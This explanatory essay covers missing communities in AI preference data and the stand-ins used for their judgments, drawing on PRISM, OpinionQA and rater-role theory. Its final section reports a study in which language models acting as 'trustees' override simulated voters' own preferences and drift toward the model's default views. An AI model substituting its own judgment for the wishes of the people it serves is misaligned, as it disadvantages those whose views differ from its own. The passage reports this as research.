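# Whose preferences stand in when a community's feedback is missing from AI training

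## How communities go missing from the feedback that trains AI models

Preference data record which responses from an AI model people prefer, or how they rate them. Developers use these data to train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who supply the judgments are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and a project's raters together form its rater pool. The target population is the people the developers want the model to serve, so the data should reflect their judgments.

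A pool of raters may have forty people or a few thousand, while the model is released to millions. Many communities supply few or none of the raters, and projects then use a stand-in for their judgments. A stand-in is any substitute source, such as another group's ratings, an outsider's guess at what the community would prefer, a simulation by a language model, or a spokesperson.

No one can tell whether a community is missing from the feedback until the developer specifies the target population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a national average and a figure for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey. In their hypothetical example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these shares still predicts correctly that half of the whole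 population chooses A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### From ratings to a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever the writing contains, including abuse. The dominant method for correcting this with preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps.

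Raters first rank different responses to the same request. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked four to nine at a time, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what AI companies have published about this process. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, so four responses without ties yield six comparisons. If several raters judged the same responses, the developers then combine their answers, for instance by majority vote, and a minority's view can be lost at this stage.

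The third step is to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and a response and returns a score. A common recipe, which Google used for its Gemma models, is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the first response, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.85. That difference would be the same whether the other 30 raters were scattered across the population or all came from one community, because the formula has no term for who they were.

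In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. With either method, the human preferences used in training come from people in the rater pool.

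### Who the raters are

PRISM is a public dataset with unusually full records of its raters. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening request, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses.

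To get a varied group of participants, the researchers matched samples in Britain and the United States to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited separately elsewhere so that the busiest countries on Prolific would not dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Even so, 26% lived in the United States and 23% in Britain, 65% were White, and 59% had a university degree. Only 31 of the 1,500 described themselves as Muslim. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the two census samples account for part of the tilt towards the West. The rest comes from who signs up to Prolific.

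Earlier pools were much narrower. In a 2022 Anthropic project, 28 raters, all living in the United States, gave more than 80% of the feedback. OpenAI had 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and of those who answered a questionnaire, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States. Although that pool looks less Western than PRISM's, Chalkidis notes that OpenAI had screened applicants, largely on how well they agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content and about which responses were better. Such a test can turn away people who judge as most of their community would, even if it admits others from that community.

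The public knows very little about commercial rater pools since then. Chalkidis reviewed the documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, including releases up to 2025. OpenAI gave no further information about its raters for GPT-4 or any later model. Anthropic wrote that for Claude 3 and Claude 4 it worked with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but disclosed neither the number of raters nor their demographics. Developers now also rely more on judgments that other models generate, which makes the human share of the feedback even harder to trace.

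Press coverage provides a little information for 2026. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid tier of AI training work that draws in professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports on start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor, which sells training data, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The article follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya, whose managers never told her whose AI she was training. It also reports that data companies advertise their experts' CVs, but a CV is poor evidence of which communities the experts belong to.

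Academic work is only somewhat more open about who its raters are. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave the source of the raters for 90% of tasks, in broad terms such as "crowdworkers", but gave their proficiency in the language for only 24%. These rates may be higher than in the field as a whole, because the search favoured papers that emphasised human judgments. Some recent datasets are better documented. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the 3,603 raters in five countries who contributed to the Community Alignment dataset.

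### Never asked, barely asked, barred, unwilling

Communities drop out of a rater pool for different reasons, and PRISM's records contain an instance of each.

Some people are never invited to give feedback. No PRISM participant lived in India, Nigeria or China. The researchers could recruit only people already on Prolific, and they asked for fluent English speakers living in their country of birth, so that expatriates would not fill the national quotas. All 6,584 Prolific workers in Africa who met these conditions were in South Africa. PRISM does include 19 people born in Nigeria, but all of them had moved abroad. A summary that lists "Africa, 118 participants" would give readers no reason to suspect any of this.

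Other communities take part, but in numbers too small to provide much information. Worldwide, eight PRISM participants described themselves in terms that the researchers classed as Indigenous or First Peoples. If one of the eight changes their mind about a response, the group's approval rate moves by more than 12 percentage points. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered the questionnaire, one lived in India, one in Brazil and one in Zimbabwe. A group this small can mislead more than a missing one, because its row in the demographic table makes the community look represented.

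Study rules exclude some people altogether. PRISM admitted nobody under 18, although many of the students who use chatbots for homework help are children. The study also ran only on laptops and desktop computers, which excluded anyone who goes online solely by phone. A new interface would let phone users take part, but a bigger recruitment budget would not remove the age limit, which protects children.

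Finally, people may decline. PRISM counts 86 participants as having withheld their ethnicity, and 104 completed the survey but have no conversations on record. Both figures overstate refusal. The researchers put ethnicity answers such as "american" under "Prefer not to say" when they had no other information to use, and two cyberattacks interrupted some participants mid-task. These are individual decisions, but a community can also refuse as a body, which matters greatly to advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. A dataset of volunteers could hardly record such a refusal, since the people concerned would never have signed up.

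The reason a community is missing affects what a developer can ethically do about it. With money and a second recruitment platform, a developer might have found raters in Lagos, but still would not have brought in a twelve-year-old. When people have declined to take part, finding a stand-in for them may amount to overruling their decision.

### Doing nothing also picks a stand-in

When a community's feedback is missing, the finished model will still answer that community's requests according to what the existing raters preferred. Each group of raters counts roughly in proportion to the ratings it happened to supply. A developer who notices the gap may be inclined to leave it alone because they think any substitute for the community would be guesswork, but this makes the existing raters the substitute by default.

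The 2024 PRISM paper tested how much this matters. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from their American sample, had each panel choose the model it rated highest on average, and then checked how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that served the population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 White participants chose models that did better on the population average than the mixed panels' choices, so a developer watching only that average would have counted this as an improvement, even though participants who were not White ended up worse off.

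The experiment is limited evidence about training because the panels chose among finished models and did not shape a new one. No panel's choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was American participants' top choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

One training method has an explicit default for people who gave no feedback. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the PRISM ratings so that it learned a numerical profile for each rater, which steers the responses that rater gets. Someone who has rated nothing gets a generic profile, which captures what the raters have in common. A user in Nigeria would therefore get responses shaped by the shared tastes of raters, none of whom live in Nigeria. The team also trained a version on everyone's ratings together, without personal profiles, and it did almost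 as well with returning participants. That result is encouraging for people in the pool, but the test could not cover anyone outside it.

One commercial example comes from 凤凰网, which reported on a worker named Katya. Her second job for Mercor was to judge chatbot conversations on how well the bot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Katya had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, and the offer scheduled her induction meeting for 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The job of judging what tone suits a learner in Vietnam went to whoever was available that Sunday evening. This is one worker's story, and other raters may have checked her judgments.

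In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that raters' judgments become the "human preferences" that a model learns, but that project managers and clients often choose which values those judgments should serve. When a community's feedback is missing, raters, managers and clients in effect decide for it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues also warn that people with a stake in these systems endorse the status quo when they stay passive.

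### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer is building a chatbot for a region with a city majority, a rural majority (people in the countryside who speak the region's main language) and a small language minority, M. The chatbot gives a blunt reply to a common question, and the developer wants to know how many people would find that reply acceptable.

| Group | Share of target population | Share who accept the blunt reply | Raters in pool A | Raters in pool B |
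|---|---|---|---|---|
| City majority | 60% | 80% | 700 | 700 |
| Rural majority | 35% | 60% | 290 | 300 |
| Language minority M | 5% | 30% | 10 | 0 |

The acceptance shares are the true figures for each whole group. A real developer would not know them and would see only the raters' answers. In pool A, 4 of the 10 raters from M accept the reply. Pool B has no raters from M, so if the developer trains on it as it stands, 1,000 people from outside M will determine how blunt the chatbot is with M's members.

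## Finding out who is missing and whether it matters

To audit a rater pool, a developer names the groups in the target population, counts the raters from each, tests whether the groups judge differently, and checks whether the available responses include any that a missing group would choose. The developer has to name the groups first, because any group left off the list will not be counted.

### Counting raters by group

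In the invented example, the developer can easily count who is missing because they know that group M makes up 5% of the target population. A representative pool of 1,000 raters would have 50 people from M, but pool A has 10 and pool B has none. Both pools also have 700 raters from the city majority instead of 600.

People outside the AI companies can seldom make even this simple comparison. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out that public preference datasets rarely describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM does. Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 does not show which of its 115 raters made which choice, according to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For Google's Gemini, Chalkidis found a statement that the company considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation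 and evaluation initiatives", but could not tell whether those initiatives included collecting preference data.

Even a detailed record covers only the categories someone thought to ask about. The Community Alignment dataset contains subsets of raters, 2,215 people in all, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of its five countries. A religious minority or the speakers of a regional dialect could be missing from every subset without affecting that balance.

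### Whether community raters judge differently

A group's absence distorts the ratings only if its members would have judged differently from the people who took part. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with comments that readers had posted under news articles. A recruitment company assembled three non-overlapping pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. The paper reports hundreds of raters but doesn't give the number in each pool.

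Each pool rated the same 25,500 comments. The researchers selected equal numbers of comments that mentioned African Americans, comments that mentioned LGBTQ people, and comments that mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, producing 382,500 annotations. The raters marked how toxic each comment was, meaning how likely it was to drive people out of a discussion by being rude or disrespectful, and whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

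Goyal and colleagues compared the pools' odds of applying each label, meaning the chance that a rater applies it divided by the chance that they do not. The table shows the control pool's odds divided by each community pool's odds, so a figure below 1 means that control raters were less likely than community raters to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
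|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not statistically significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

LGBTQ raters were more likely than the control pool to call comments toxic, while African American raters' toxicity scores did not differ reliably from the control pool's. Most of these effects are small. If LGBTQ raters call 10% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 implies about 9.6% for the control pool. African American raters differed from the control pool on the other four labels, most of all on threats, and were less likely to label comments as insults.

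These overall figures hide a lot of disagreement because it ran in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a community pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Four of the five control raters thought that "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" was toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. A comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour was rated toxic by all five LGBTQ raters and by no control rater. Of the comments with gaps this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the two pools' averages were equal.

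Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since two random groups of five raters from the same community would also sometimes differ by a full point. Comments about identity may also be harder for anyone to judge. But the choice of raters did affect the models that Goyal and colleagues trained on the ratings. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ ratings scored 0.792 and the control model 0.746. On a test set from the original news comments, which ordinary crowdworkers had labelled, the control model scored higher, with 0.903 against 0.869. A developer who used only the second test would have concluded that LGBTQ raters made the model worse.

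One way to tell a community's shared view from ordinary disagreement is to compare how much its members agree with each other and how much they agree with outsiders, as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) does for safety ratings. Low agreement across all raters is a poor guide to whether a community has a shared view. In the two datasets covered by *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), raters agreed about equally little on the toxicity of comments (0.27) and the safety of chatbot conversations (0.24), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet the raters' demographics strongly predicted their toxicity ratings and only weakly predicted their safety ratings.

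These comparisons work best when raters from different groups judge the same items. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own requests, so a gap between two groups may come from the subjects they raised. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Groups may not differ on some subjects. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge what someone should do in each of a series of scenarios, and their preferences were consistent across the recorded nationalities, ages and genders. The paper recommends a larger sample with a wider range of backgrounds, so its result is only weak support for leaving out other groups.

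Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should therefore ask some raters the same question twice before attributing a gap to their community. But if members of a small group seem inconsistent because they are working in their second language, removing inconsistent raters will make the group even smaller.

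Pool A illustrates how much a developer can learn from ten raters. Four of the ten raters from M accept the blunt reply. Suppose the 990 raters from outside M answer exactly as their groups would, so that 734 of them, or 74%, accept it. If M's members were just as willing to accept it, four or fewer of the ten would do so only about 2% of the time. That is fair evidence of a difference, although a developer who ran the same test on 100 replies should expect a couple of results like this by luck. The size of the difference remains very uncertain, since four out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 17% and 69%. The developer also can't tell M apart from the rural majority, because ten raters from a group with a 60% acceptance rate would include four or fewer who accept about one time in six.

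### Responses nobody was offered

Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If every candidate response is secular, both kinds of rater will pick a secular one, and the dataset won't show that they disagree.

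The team behind the dataset, mostly researchers at Meta, measured how often this could happen. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for them, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These participants were separate from the 3,603 raters who supplied the dataset's comparisons. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing. Two responses were prepared to express opposite values and a third to express a balance between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's model Llama.

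The analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely along both. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model produced four candidates in the usual way, by answering the same request four separate times, at least one expressed traditional values in just 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer.

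A further experiment shows why more raters would not have solved the problem. To imitate a full pool of raters who all want the same thing, the researchers had an AI judge compare PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and choose whichever was closer to a given value, for instance the more traditional one. Models trained on those choices barely moved towards the value. The researchers then replaced the responses with sets of four that a single model had written together, under an instruction to "represent diverse values". Models trained on choices from these sets beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time, according to the judge. Because the same judge made the choices and scored the results, this is evidence that the responses on offer matter, but weaker evidence that people would notice the change.

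The researchers used the same technique to write most of the opening responses in Community Alignment. In their tests, it raised the share of candidate sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival response from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lacked one or the other, and the technique may also miss preferences about other things, such as how a young person should address an elder.

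Missing options and missing people need separate remedies. If every candidate reply in the invented example is blunt, recruiting 50 people from M will only show which blunt reply they mind least. If the developer adds a courteous, indirect reply but recruits nobody from M, the raters may vote it down. A "none of these" button or a space for raters to write their own answer would help expose a missing option, but only if people who want that option are among the raters.

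### Evidence from outside the pool

Pool B contains no answers from M, so the developer cannot compare M's judgments with anyone else's. Even perfect agreement between the city and rural raters would be no evidence that M agrees with them. Researchers face the same limit when choosing which communities to study. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 people judged the toxicity of posts about minority groups. It covers eight of the 13 groups in its source collection, partly because those eight were well represented among Prolific's workers.

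Opinion polls offer a way round this, because pollsters have already questioned some groups that are missing from rater pools. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the method with a dataset called OpinionQA. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and put them to nine language models. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer, both in the whole country and in 60 demographic groups. Their alignment score is

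$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(q)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where Q is the set of questions and N is the number of answers to a question. W is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which the model's answers would have to shift to match the people's. Suppose that everyone in a group picks the first of four answers, from "A great deal" to "Not at all". A model that always picks the second answer is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the last is three steps away and scores 0.

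A model can score highly on this measure and still miss a view entirely. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose the first of three answers, 20% the second and 10% the third, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. If the answers form a scale, the model scores 0.95 even though it predicts that nobody chooses the third answer.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models' views differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views differ on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap and to shift models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on text, scored 0.772 for similarity to the views of very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. For text-davinci-003, a later model tuned on human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.721. All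 nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a closer match as a goal in itself, since some survey opinions may be racist.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven publicly available reward models, mostly with data from 2024. Yang converted the models' scores for the possible answers into shares to compare them with the survey results. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.3 for ethnic groups.

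The reward models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education, which is nearly the reverse of the 2023 study, where models leaned towards educated people. The method may partly explain this. When a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the conversion produces nearly equal shares, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided. That would also fit Yang's finding that strongly ideological groups were among the worst matched. Until someone tests this explanation, neither study is a safe guide to which groups today's models favour.

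A mismatch with the polls also does not prove that the rater pool caused it. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that some of its leanings come from that stage. Polls also have gaps. OpinionQA covers only the United States, in English, and its questions are about subjects such as guns and privacy. Even a poll that included M would probably not have had a question about how blunt a chatbot should be.

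### Failures in use

For communities with neither raters nor polls, the first evidence may be a reported failure. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026) collects such cases for Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. One concerns Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", according to a passage quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026).

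Every patient would want the correct word, so preferences are not in dispute here. The more likely cause is a shortage of text to learn from. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* explains that languages from low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online. Still, a few raters who read Tigrinya could have caught the errors before patients saw them. A tone that M's members find rude would be harder to detect from outside, because people who dislike a chatbot's manner may simply stop using it.

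Some harms would not appear in preference data. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* mentions credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers from finance, an exclusion nobody would discover by comparing two chatbot replies. Elizabeth Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a think tank, told Chandran that the central issue is who gets to define what counts as a safety problem. Whoever designs an audit has a similar power, because they choose which groups to count and which responses to test. In the invented example, the developer can learn that M dislikes blunt replies only because someone thought to ask about bluntness.

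## Deciding what the stand-in is supposed to supply

Suppose the developer with pool B finds a teacher from the city who has worked in M's schools for twenty years. The developer asks what share of M's members would accept the blunt reply, and the teacher says 30%, which is correct. The developer has learned something true about M, but M did not choose the teacher, and the developer could not honestly tell M's members that their community had a say in how the chatbot talks to them.

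Whether the teacher is a good enough stand-in depends on what the developer wants raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about something the designers don't know, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. Each role calls for different people, a different question, and a different way of checking and combining the answers.

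### Extension, evidence and authority

Raters who extend the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT, and its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Such raters can be asked, "Which best fits company policy?" The designers can check the answers against their own and overrule any they think wrong. If raters disagree, someone has misread the policy or the policy is unclear, so taking the majority answer loses little. Anyone who learns the policy can do this work, so M's absence from the pool does not make it less accurate. But M's views affect the result only if the designers considered them when they wrote the policy.

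Raters who give evidence about facts need to know the subject. For a machine translation of medical advice into Tigrinya, an outsider who reads the language well could stand in for a native speaker. The developer would ask the rater whether, given what they know, the translation is correct. Agreement is a sensible check because all the raters are judging the same fact, and a majority vote can be more reliable than one rater. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. Outsiders who share a misconception about M do not make independent mistakes, so adding more of them would help much less. Coyne also cites standpoint epistemology, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Outsiders may not foresee how a reply would hurt someone in M, so judgments about harm need raters from a wide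 range of positions.

Evidence about a community's views can come from its members, if they form a representative sample, or from people who are good at detecting what members think. The teacher belongs to the second group, so the developer has to ask about members' preferences. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters for the Community Alignment dataset were told to rank responses by their own preferences, with the instruction "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value". That wording suits a member of M, but a teacher who followed it would report a city teacher's preferences. The developer should instead ask the teacher, "How many of M's members would accept this reply?" and record the answer as a share, because a majority verdict of "unacceptable" would hide the 30% of M who don't mind the reply.

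Agreement between raters is a poor check on this kind of evidence, because people in a community differ. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group was asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement was 0.20, where 1 is full agreement. A group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, apparently because its members fell back on their own views. A developer who wanted to survey opinion and discarded the first group's dissenters would lose the differences the survey was meant to record. The right check on the teacher is what M's members say, and pool B contains nothing from them.

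When raters hold authority, who they are matters, and knowing M well does not qualify the teacher for the role. Coyne says the developer should choose raters at random or so that they represent the population, and should not screen them for agreement with the designers or with each other. The question they answer should make the decision explicit, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given reply. How to combine their answers is then a question of fairness. Majority rule is the default, and it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. M makes up 5% of the region and may lose every vote about tone, so this defence is weak in its case.

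The blunt reply is a hard case for Coyne's scheme because it fits two categories. Coyne treats a chatbot's general style, such as whether it sounds excited or neutral, mainly as the company's choice, since no fact settles it and the company owns the product. But Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on a community's standards, which calls for evidence about its views. The developer can use evidence to find out whether M's members would find the reply rude, and then decide whether the chatbot should be blunt with them anyway. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

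Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality that calls for a different role, and warns developers not to advertise one role while using another. If the developer used the teacher's estimate but announced that M had helped design the chatbot, responsibility for any harm would seem to shift towards M while the developer kept all the control.

### Can a pool without M decide for M?

Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no authority over anyone, but argues that a group of raters can acquire some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to follow its judgments. The first condition draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lottery (sortition). Designers usually give their consent through the way they set up the raters' role. The group would then work as a "mini-legislature" whose choices give the designers a reason to act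 even when they disagree.

Some readers may find "authority" too grand a word for people comparing chatbot replies. Coyne replies that it means only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons that don't rest on superior knowledge. Another objection is that raters usually judge replies against a stated value such as harmlessness, and so can only supply evidence about what is harmless. Coyne answers that many cases are so open-ended that the raters are really deciding what the value requires. A third objection is that raters seem to have no independence, because the designers create the process and the raters answer to them. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions. The comparison holds only if designers let raters do the same, and a developer can discard a batch of ratings far more quietly than a government can abolish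 an agency.

Pool B fails Coyne's first condition. A random draw of 1,000 people from the region would almost certainly include some of M's members, so their absence means the selection was neither random nor representative. But if the developer held a fair lottery to choose only 40 people, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the pool would include nobody from M 13% of the time. Such a pool would be random but not representative, and Coyne's condition does not settle whether M's members would have reason to accept its decisions.

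Coyne mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn a place. That would justify reserving seats for M, but the developer would still have to decide who should sit in them if nobody from M comes forward. A spokesperson need not be elected, since theorists such as Wendy Salkin study informal representatives who never stood for office. Still, the teacher would need a better claim to the seat than a record of good guesses.

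In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) doubt that rating replies amounts to deciding anything. They regard RLHF as a technique for building norms into a model, and the choice of norms as a separate problem. A developer could give that choice either to experts or to the people affected, so hiring raters is not democratic in itself.

Their analysis also helps explain why the teacher seems adequate for some purposes and not for others. One reason to let affected people decide is that they know what is good for them, so the chatbot should turn out better for them. If that is the developer's reason, an accurate prediction of their preferences provides much of what the developer needs. The other reason is that it may be wrong to impose values on people without giving them a say, however good the outcome, and an accurate prediction doesn't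 address that concern. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this second argument concerns coercion, but they note that its supporters must first establish that a model's alignment can coerce its users. That would be hard to argue if M's members can ignore the chatbot, but easier if they must use it to claim a pension.

### Showing a view, adopting it or matching its share

A developer who only wants evidence still has to decide how much of it they need. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning that it reflects people's differing values. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one takes on a particular perspective when someone asks it to, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

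To show the range of views, the developer mainly needs to know that a view exists, and Pool B may be enough for that. If its raters answer as their groups would, 140 city raters and 120 rural raters reject the blunt reply, so the developer knows that many people dislike it. The pool could miss an objection specific to M, for example that the reply leaves out a greeting owed to elders. The developer could learn of that objection from an outsider or a local newspaper.

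The developer must then decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the threshold is 10% of the region, a view unique to M could not qualify even if every member held it. Without a threshold, the model may give a fringe opinion as much space as a common one. Polling M separately would avoid the first problem, but researchers have hardly begun to test how well models cover the views within a single group. Wu and Bodhwani's review of 70 works found none meeting its criteria that measured this for a country or a smaller group.

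Adopting M's perspective takes more knowledge, because the developer has to know what M's members think and how much they differ. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite stereotyping. A model that rejected every blunt reply on M's behalf would be wrong about three members in ten.

Such a model can also look more faithful than it is. Suppose it accepts the blunt reply 74% of the time by default and 5% of the time when told to answer as a member of M. The true figure for M is 30%, so this large change reduces the error only from 44 percentage points to 25. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring whether the instruction brings the model closer to real people's answers, but without answers from M, the developer can measure only how much the model's answers change.

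To match proportions, the developer needs to know how common a view is, and the choice of population matters a great deal. Suppose the developer knows the true figures for the city and rural majorities. The people in those two groups who accept the reply make up 69% of the region (60% × 80% plus 35% × 60%). M can add at most 5 percentage points, so the regional figure must lie between 69% and 74%. A developer who only wants the regional figure can report that range without a stand-in, but the figure for M alone could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

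A chatbot that matched the region would not suit M's members either, because it would treat bluntness as acceptable about 70% of the time with everyone, including them. Tuning may also pull the model away from the region's proportions, as it pulled models away from American opinion in the OpinionQA study. Sorensen and colleagues saw the same pattern on international surveys, where every tuned version they tested was further from people's answers than the original model. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 means identical proportions. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason to test a newer model's proportions before relying on them.

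### Following a community's wishes or judging its interests

Even a stand-in who knows exactly what M's members want may think they would be better off with something else. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what the people they represent would do, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that the two ideas place contradictory demands on a representative. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

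Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a language model takes each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, and then had four models vote on policies for each of them. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the person in the short and long term. One version of the experiment combined the scores like this:

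$$U = \alpha \, u_{\text{short}} + (1 - \alpha) \, u_{\text{long}}$$

The trustee voted for whichever option had the higher weighted total. For example, if "yes" scored 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" scored 60 and 50, "yes" would win whenever the long term carried more than half the weight.

On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more like the model's default, which is how it voted when given no biography. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57% to 72%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes cast for Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under delegates and almost 62% under trustees, while the figure for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. When a model decides what is good for people,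 those whose views differ most from its own therefore have the most to lose.

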